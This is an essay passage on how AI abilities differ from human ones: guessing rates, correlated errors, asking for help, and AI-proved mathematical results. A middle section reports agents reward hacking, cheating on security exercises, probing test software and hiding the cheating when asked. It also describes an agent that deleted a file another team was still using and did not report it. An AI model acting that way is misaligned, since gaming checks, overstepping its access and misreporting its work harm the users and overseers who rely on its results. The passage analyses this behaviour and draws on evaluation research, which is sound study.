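Jaggedness is defined relative to human ability. Measured against a pocket calculator, a mathematician who can prove theorems but can't multiply two eight-digit numbers in her head is jagged too. An uneven profile therefore shows that a system differs from people, but not which of the two has general ability and which has a collection of special ones.

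### Guessing

A person who doesn't know the answer to a question can say so. Artificial Analysis measures how often models do this on a broad set of factual questions. Its "hallucination rate" covers only the questions a model failed to answer correctly:

guessing rate = wrong answers / questions not answered correctly

The rate was 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at its highest effort setting. The firm measured 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon in the same autumn, and Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributes part of that model's overall gain to fewer hallucinations.

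Only Claude Fable 5.2 got more of the facts right than Astra. If one model answers 60 questions out of 100 correctly and guesses wrongly on 59% of the rest, it gives about 24 wrong answers. If another answers 50 correctly and guesses wrongly on 4% of the rest, it gives 2. The first model is then right in 71% of the answers it offers, compared with 96% for the second, although the first answers more questions correctly. A low guessing rate is not useful by itself, because a model that refused every question would score zero.

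How a test or a training run awards points could produce this difference. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs c points and "I don't know" earns nothing, then guessing pays whenever the chance of being right, p, satisfies

p > c / (1 + c)

When wrong answers carry no penalty, any guess is worth making. A model rewarded only for correct answers would therefore learn to guess, as students do in exams that don't deduct marks for mistakes. If a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 9, answering is worthwhile only when the answer is more than 90% likely to be right.

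People also guess when nothing is at stake. In an American survey, George Bishop and colleagues (1980) asked people about the "Public Affairs Act", which did not exist. About a third gave an opinion on it. Far fewer did so when the interviewer first asked whether they had one. In people, as in models, how often they guess depends on how the question is asked and on the consequences of honestly saying "don't know". The gap between 59% and 4% also makes it hard to argue that language models guess by nature.

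### Passing the check without doing the task

Agents sometimes engage in reward hacking, which Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, defines as "satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent". Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports how often agents do this on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios: 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, gives 62.8% for Google's older Gemini 3.8 Flash and describes one of the cases. An agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

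Cheating can make an agent look more capable than it is. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) checked 1,518 runs by 22 models on security exercises. With ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the time but solved the exercise honestly only 26.1% of the time, so more than a third of the passes involved cheating. The strictest instructions, which listed what was forbidden and threatened automatic failure, cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, though four models cheated more under some of the stricter prompts. Testers also can't rely on asking an agent whether it cheated. In *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, Constantin (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found cheating by all five models it tested, and that most would not admit it when asked.

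People also game the measures they are judged by. By 2016, employees of the American bank Wells Fargo had opened around two million accounts that customers may never have authorised, because managers judged them on the number of accounts they opened. In a milder case, some teachers coach pupils for the exam and neglect the subject. The cause seems to be much the same as when an agent trained by reinforcement learning does this, in that the reward is tied to something easier to measure than the real goal.

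Cheating is weak evidence that agents merely complete patterns, because an agent that finds an unplanned way past a check has noticed something about its surroundings and used it. In Kouremetis's exercises, stricter instructions shifted the cheating from looking up published answers to probing the software that ran the test. Those results are totals over many runs, so they don't prove that any one agent changed its approach, and some of the tricks may be habits from training. Still, cheating is mainly a failure of aims rather than ability, since the agent with the shared storage was able to free up space.

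### Many copies, one mistake

A company can run thousands of copies of a model at once, all with the same parameters and therefore the same weaknesses. If 1,000 human drivers each have an independent 1% chance of stalling on any given day, about ten will stall each day, which barely disrupts a city. A fleet of 1,000 identical cars that all stall together on one day in a hundred has the same average, but it can go months without a stall and then have a thousand in one afternoon. The power cut that affected Waymo's cars had a much milder effect, but it followed the same pattern because one event raised uncertainty in many cars' software at once.

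Shared errors also weaken a common safeguard, which is to ask several systems and take the majority answer. If three advisers are each wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%

of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, the majority is wrong 10% of the time, and consulting three of them was a waste of money. Real copies of a model fall somewhere in between, since chance affects which tokens each one writes.

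Choosing models from different companies helps less than one might hope, because they often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random errors would agree only a third of the time, since each question had three wrong choices. The larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies and had different designs. These models are at least a year and a half old, and newer ones may differ. The ring attack on KataGo likewise worked on other Go programs.

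People's errors are also far from independent, as their shared mistakes with Wason's cards and the gorilla film show. Colleagues who trained at the same school will share some of its errors. But copies of GPT-6.2 Astra all have the same background, while an organisation can usually find a person with a different one.

### Relying on a system that fails elsewhere

Anyone who gives work to an agent needs to know which tasks it will fail, and they can't learn this from an average score. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time might fail at random, or it might fail every task of one kind and no others. In the second case, a user who knows the weak spot can keep those tasks back, but a user who doesn't might give the agent only those tasks and have all of them fail. For this reason, Morris and colleagues argue for measuring each model's profile of strengths and weaknesses.

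Users often predict what a model can do from their experience of people. An interviewer who hears someone explain a proof can assume that person can also count the letters in a word. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024), Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan tested how well such inferences work on models. They collected about 19,000 judgements in which people saw whether a model or a person had answered one question correctly, then predicted whether it would get another right. These predictions followed consistent patterns, but the models' performance didn't match them. When the stakes were high, a more capable model such as GPT-4 could do worse than a weaker one on the questions people would choose to give it, because its successes led them to overestimate what else it could do. The study is too old to show which mistakes current models make, but its reasoning still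 applies to any system whose abilities don't cluster as human ones do.

These differences can also be useful. The person and the agent who each failed 50 tasks had only two or three failures in common, so if each could detect the other's mistakes, together they would catch almost all of them. This depends on people noticing errors they aren't used to looking for, and on an agent or its user asking for help at the right time.

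Asking for help is a sensible response to an unexpected situation, and people do it all the time. A junior doctor who calls a consultant about a strange rash has coped with it well. Asking is worthwhile when

p × L > a

where p is the chance of getting it wrong alone, L is the cost of a mistake and a is the cost of asking. With a 2% chance of a $1,000 mistake, an agent should ask whenever that costs less than $20. The Waymo case shows that a depends on how many others are asking. One car can't see the length of the queue, so a rule that was right on an ordinary day was wrong in a city-wide power cut. The company's update supplies some of the missing information.

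Tests of agents often count a request for help as a failure. OpenAI's 46% covers only tasks completed without human intervention, so a task in which the agent stopped to ask a good question wouldn't count. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* reports that over six months, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one intervention. That figure combines cases where a researcher had to correct the agent with cases where the agent asked for help as any careful employee might. Judging how well agents handle surprises would require counting the two separately.

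### Experience or kind

Defenders of learned systems reply that all these differences come from experience. Tseng and colleagues suspect that KataGo's weakness comes from playing only against itself. Its opponent always had the same strengths and blind spot, and so never exploited the mistake in training, whereas a club player meets dozens of people with different habits. The argument is even stronger for language models. Two Google models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 4 Neon, cheated at such different rates that the cause must lie in their training or design.

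But nine rounds of practice against ring attacks did not cure KataGo's weakness to them, as they should have if it lacked only experience. An amateur needs only a sentence of explanation to learn the defense. This suggests that amateurs and KataGo differ in how much they learn from the same experience, which is what Chollet's definition of intelligence measures. A better training method might remove the difference.

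Nobody can tell KataGo to watch out for rings, but people can explain things to a language model, so in this respect the model is closer to the amateur than to KataGo. A paragraph of instructions removed most of the cheating in Kouremetis's exercises, though some remained and a few models got worse. An explanation therefore works less reliably on an agent than on most people.

The reply does not apply to shared errors. More training can reduce the number of mistakes a model makes, but its copies will still share the ones that remain. This differs from people, but it has nothing to do with whether the model reasons, since exact duplicates of a careful engineer would also share all of her mistakes.

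## New proofs and discoveries as evidence of reasoning

If the limit premise is right and a system copes only with what resembles its training data, it should rarely, if ever, answer a question that nobody has answered before.

In 2026, AI systems solved many open problems in mathematics. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been solved in the previous six months. That is more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025 combined, when the most solved in a single year was four. The count doesn't show how the systems solved the problems or how far the solutions were from anything in the training data, so it helps to look at particular results.

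### Covering every edge twice

A graph is a set of points joined by lines, called edges. A cycle is a route along edges that returns to its start without visiting any other point twice. In a triangular pyramid, the boundary of each of the four faces is a cycle, and each edge borders two faces, so the four cycles cover every edge exactly twice. About fifty years ago, several mathematicians independently conjectured that every graph has such a collection of cycles, unless it contains a bridge, which is an edge whose removal would disconnect two parts of the graph. The conjecture is easy to prove for graphs that can be drawn on a flat sheet without crossing edges, because the boundaries of their regions provide the cycles, but other graphs have no such regions to use.

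According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra reportedly solves a 50-year-old math problem*, 64 subagents working in parallel produced a proof of the cycle double cover conjecture in just under an hour. In *Prompt used for "A proof of the cycle double cover conjecture"*, OpenAI defined the terms and asked the model to resolve the conjecture completely. It also told the model not to give up, according to Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture*. In *The cycle double cover theorem*, the mathematician Johannes Carmesin explains how people verified the result and confirms that "the proof is correct".

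No training document can have contained this proof, so the model didn't retrieve it whole, but it could still have assembled it from familiar parts. The mathematician Thomas Bloom praised the proof but criticised its lack of citations, which makes it harder for readers to tell which ideas came from earlier papers. The origins of the matrix multiplication method are easier to trace because other researchers have since analysed its components.

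### Why the exponent is 9/4

A matrix is a grid of numbers. The textbook way to multiply two n × n matrices takes n³ multiplications, or 8 when n is 2. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do the 2 × 2 case with 7. The entries can themselves be matrices, so the saving repeats at every scale, and for large matrices the number of operations grows like n to the power log₂ 7, or about 2.81. More generally, a recipe that multiplies v × v matrices with r multiplications gives

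exponent = log r / log v

A recipe for 16 × 16 matrices that used 512 multiplications instead of 4,096 would give an exponent of 9/4. The lowest exponent that any method can approach is called ω. It is at least 2, because the product of two n × n matrices has n² entries. By 2026, people had lowered the upper bound on ω to about 2.3712.

On 6 October, OpenAI released a proof that ω is at most 9/4. Pass (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, explains and generalises the trick it starts from. Suppose someone wants to multiply a polynomial A by c + 1 others, P₁ to P_{c+1}. They can instead multiply A by the c differences P₁ − zP₂, P₂ − zP₃ and so on, where z is the variable. When they shift the results and add them up, everything in the middle cancels:

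(AP₁ − zAP₂) + (zAP₂ − z²AP₃) + … = AP₁ − z^c AP_{c+1}

If c is large enough, the two products that remain don't overlap. That reveals AP₁, and the others follow from it one by one. There is also an unused gap between the two, and the method uses the gap to carry part of one more product. So c multiplications yield c + 2 results, at the cost of slightly longer polynomials. Repeating this in many variables gives any exponent above

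(3/2) × log(1 + 3/(c − 1)) / log(1 + 2/c)

With c = 10, this is about 2.367, which beats the old record. As c grows, the ratio of the logarithms approaches 3/2, and the exponent approaches 3/2 × 3/2 = 9/4. The method has no practical use because it would save time only on enormous matrices.

Much of this recombines known ideas. OpenAI's proof uses a framework that Strassen published in 1988, and sums whose middle terms cancel are a standard exercise. But the recent records came from refining an identity from 1990, whereas OpenAI's model started from polynomial multiplication and found a use for it that specialists had missed. Pass then built an explicit algorithm on the idea, and *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) gave another.

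In November, OpenAI released a proof that no method can do better, so ω is exactly 9/4. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, summarises the argument as a proof by contradiction. Anyone with a faster method could use it to repeatedly shrink a type of network that tests whether the words in a list are all different. The network would eventually become smaller than the minimum size that a separate theorem sets for such networks. OpenAI also wrote the result for the exponent in Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof.

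This second result is harder to explain as pattern completion, because most of the literature pointed the other way. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls colleagues who were extremely confident that ω, the exponent of matrix multiplication, was 2. He had never expected proving that it was larger to be much easier than settling P versus NP, the most famous open problem in computer science. A model that completed the sentence "the exponent of matrix multiplication is probably" with the most likely answer would write 2. OpenAI's 2026 model instead proved that ω is larger than 2, while GPT-4 had leaned towards likely answers when it decoded ciphers.

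### Switches on a dial

Aaronson and Andris Ambainis posed their conjecture in 2009 to find out when quantum computers have a large advantage over ordinary ones. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) pictures it as a dial wired to on-off switches. The dial always reads between 0 and 1, and its reading is a sum of amounts that each depend on at most d switches. In an example with four switches, where x is 1 for "on" and 0 for "off", the reading is

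0.1 + 0.5x₄ + 0.2x₁x₂ + 0.1x₃

The influence of a switch is the squared change in the reading when somebody flips it, averaged over all settings. Switch 4 always changes the reading by 0.5, so its influence is 0.25. Switch 1 changes it by 0.2, but only when switch 2 is on, so its influence is 0.02. According to the conjecture, if the reading varies a lot and d is small, at least one switch has a sizeable influence, however many switches there are.

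A quantum computer's chance of answering "yes" after T looks at its input is a dial of this kind, with d at most 2T. An ordinary computer can imitate the quantum computer by repeatedly reading the most influential unread bit until the dial hardly varies. If the conjecture is true, this takes few steps on most inputs, so a quantum computer can't answer a yes-or-no question about random data with exponentially fewer looks than an ordinary computer.

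Since 2007, the best general guarantee had shrunk exponentially as d grew. *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (Turturean, 2026) proves that some switch has an influence of at least a constant times v^(5/2)/d⁶, where v is the variance of the reading. This guarantee shrinks much more slowly as d grows. When d is 100, d⁶ is 10¹², while 2¹⁰⁰ is about 10³⁰. Turturean works at Physical Superintelligence (PSI), a startup whose research system ran a non-public Anthropic model. The system had a complete proof on the third day of its run, and the proof checker Lean accepted it.

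Four specialists then studied the proof and wrote a guide to it. Blanc, Docter and colleagues (2026), in *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture*, trace each step to its relatives in the literature, which makes this the clearest case for judging what was new. The proof relies on certificates, which are sets of bits that settle an answer. If the question is whether any of three bits is 1, the first bit alone settles it for the input 100, but 000 requires all three. The central inequality says that when certificates are small, some bit must be influential. In one version, if half of all inputs give "yes" and the typical certificate has 10 bits for either answer, some bit has an influence of at least

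(0.5 × 0.5) / (10 × 10) = 1/400

As far as Blanc and colleagues know, nobody had proved this even for ordinary certificates, and the conjecture requires a stronger version in which bits carry fractional weights. Other parts came from earlier work. Agarwal and Ben-David had established the link between certificates and d, and Lovett and Zhang had proposed an approach using certificates in 2023, although Blanc and colleagues describe a counterexample to that approach's central conjecture.

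The model did more than follow a published plan, because it had to replace a false step with one that nobody had stated. Still, Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, thinks people would very likely have found a proof given some more years. A second proof, *A short proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture via the completion framework* (2026), supports that view, since it appeared the same month and draws partly on results from 2005 and 2021.

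### New ideas or old ones in new places

Much human mathematics could also be called "recombination", so the term need not be a criticism. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer repeats a common saying that mathematicians have only a few tricks, which they apply repeatedly. One of his own is to replace a geometric space with an object from another field, ergodic theory. He found that trick in OpenAI's "deeply creative" solutions to two problems that he says could not be further apart, which is an example of transfer.

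Other proofs contain objects that specialists don't recognise. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz spent years on the unique games conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard even to solve approximately. Aaronson (2026), in *Shtetl-Optimized*, quotes her first reaction to OpenAI's proof, which was that it introduces "a completely new bizarre code" unlike the ones people had used. She also found the paper so badly written that she needed an AI model to read it. If the system had been imitating good mathematical papers, it would have written more clearly and had more trouble devising the code.

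### Search with a checker

The sceptics' best reply is that mathematics suits machines unusually well. Its rules are fixed, a program can check a finished proof, and a failed attempt uses up only computing time. A system could therefore try enormous numbers of combinations and keep the few that work, without any insight. This account seems to fit a result from May 2026, when an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* reports that the tools already existed and that no human had tried the approach, perhaps because experts believed the conjecture. The mathematician Daniel Litt guessed that the model "got lucky".

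AI systems have produced hundreds of results, which makes luck a poor explanation. Counterexamples are also a minority of these results. Search should have produced mostly counterexamples, because it works best where a system can try one case after another. djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results among the 300 most-mentioned problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports a similar share, 21%, among the 372 results that OpenAI released on 6 October.

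The amount of computing was also modest. OpenAI says that a single agent with a single prompt produced almost all of the 372 results, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that each result took between 1 and 20 million tokens. If a proof requires 30 decisions with ten plausible options each, there are 10³⁰ possible sequences. Even at one token per attempt, 20 million tokens would cover only a negligible fraction of them.

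A checker that could detect after each decision whether the proof was still on course would cut the search to at most 300 attempts, but Lean only checks whether a step follows from earlier ones. All ten options may follow while only one leads to a proof, so the model has to judge which one to pursue. Lean also can't have selected most of the October proofs, since only 42% came with a complete certificate.

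The search for these proofs probably took place partly in training, where reinforcement learning rewarded the model on a vast number of problems with checkable answers. A sceptic could say this was the real search, but it produced a general skill at finding proofs that works even on problems nobody had solved. That skill is hard to distinguish from what mathematicians gain from their own training.

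The argument does establish that a checker makes unreliable systems useful. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems and got results on 372 of them, or 9%. Mathematicians can ignore the other 91%, but someone whose agent manages their files couldn't accept that failure rate.

### Science without fixed rules

In September, the sociologist Harry Collins accepted in *LLMs can't do frontier science because they can't invent new language* that computers can discover things people can't, but only in what he calls closed spaces, where the data are clean or the rules are fixed, as in chess, mathematics and protein folding. But much of science consists of deciding what counts as data. In the 1980s, a program called BACON supposedly rediscovered Kepler's laws of planetary motion. Collins points out that it worked from data that already fitted the laws, while Kepler had to establish which observations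 to trust. On his account, scientists settle such questions as a community, inventing language as they go, and a machine outside the community can't take part.

The 2026 proofs weaken Collins's claim about language but don't refute him, because he had already placed mathematics inside the closed spaces. The proof that ω is 9/4 introduces "sphere tensors" and a "price" for tensors, and Pass coined "polynomial packing" for a generalisation of OpenAI's trick. So a model can introduce new concepts, and a community can take up its ideas and name them. Collins's argument also differs from the objection that models only complete patterns. He locates intelligence in groups, so by his argument a physicist cut off from all colleagues would have the same difficulty, however well she reasoned.

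His point about data is stronger. The agents that ran simulated chemical tests and ignored the results failed at this part of science, although those models are now over a year old.

Demis Hassabis, the founder of DeepMind, has suggested a test that would go beyond closed spaces. The Free Press Journal, in *'It's Soon'* (2026), reports his proposal to train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. The answer can't be in the training data if that data is dated correctly. OpenAI gave its system a precise statement to prove, the cycle double cover conjecture, but in this test the system would have to work out both that Newton's theory of gravity needed replacing and what should replace it.

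A success would be very strong evidence against the limit premise, but someone could still call it mere recombination. By 1911, physicists had special relativity, Einstein's idea that gravity and acceleration feel the same, and an unexplained drift in Mercury's orbit. Mathematicians had the geometry of curved spaces. Einstein put these together to develop general relativity, so anyone who dismissed the success as recombination would have to dismiss his work for the same reason.

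If a model trained only on text from before 1912 failed to find general relativity, that would be much weaker evidence about whether it can reason than a success would be. Nearly every physicist alive in 1911 also failed to find the theory, and they could all reason. Einstein's own prediction, published that year, of how far the sun bends starlight was half the correct value. Far less text survives from before 1912 than a modern training set contains, so a weak result might only reflect too little training data.

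### When the setting itself changes

A new proof shows that a system can succeed without a known solution to copy. This refutes the premise that AI systems succeed only when a problem resembles the training data, if "resembles" means that the data contain a solution to the same problem or a close variant. The premise could still be true if "resembles" means only that related methods appear in the literature, but then it would also apply to Strassen and every other mathematician.

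The proofs give less evidence of how the models found them. Leech and colleagues note that OpenAI published its prompts and a compressed summary of the model's attempts for only ten of the October results. Outsiders mostly can't see how often the model abandoned a false lead or why, which may be what matters most when an agent faces an unfamiliar situation.

A system doing mathematics also avoids the kind of surprise that troubled agents at the command line because, as djbinder puts it, "once a theorem is proven it stays proven". A lemma that held on the first day of PSI's run still held on the third, so PSI, unlike the agent with the read-only directory, never had to consider whether something it had established had stopped being true.

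A model can be good at proving theorems but poor at adapting to a new environment. GPT-5.6 Sol, whose Ultra version proved the cycle double cover conjecture, did worse than the average person at the ARC-AGI-3 games, even with its memory restored. Later models did well at both, so the two abilities are compatible. However, the games have fixed rules, as mathematical proofs do.

When a setting changes, the model may also get no sign that anything is wrong. If a step in a Lean proof doesn't follow, Lean rejects it and the model can try again. Claude Opus 5 got no error message when the clinic session moved, and it failed every time.
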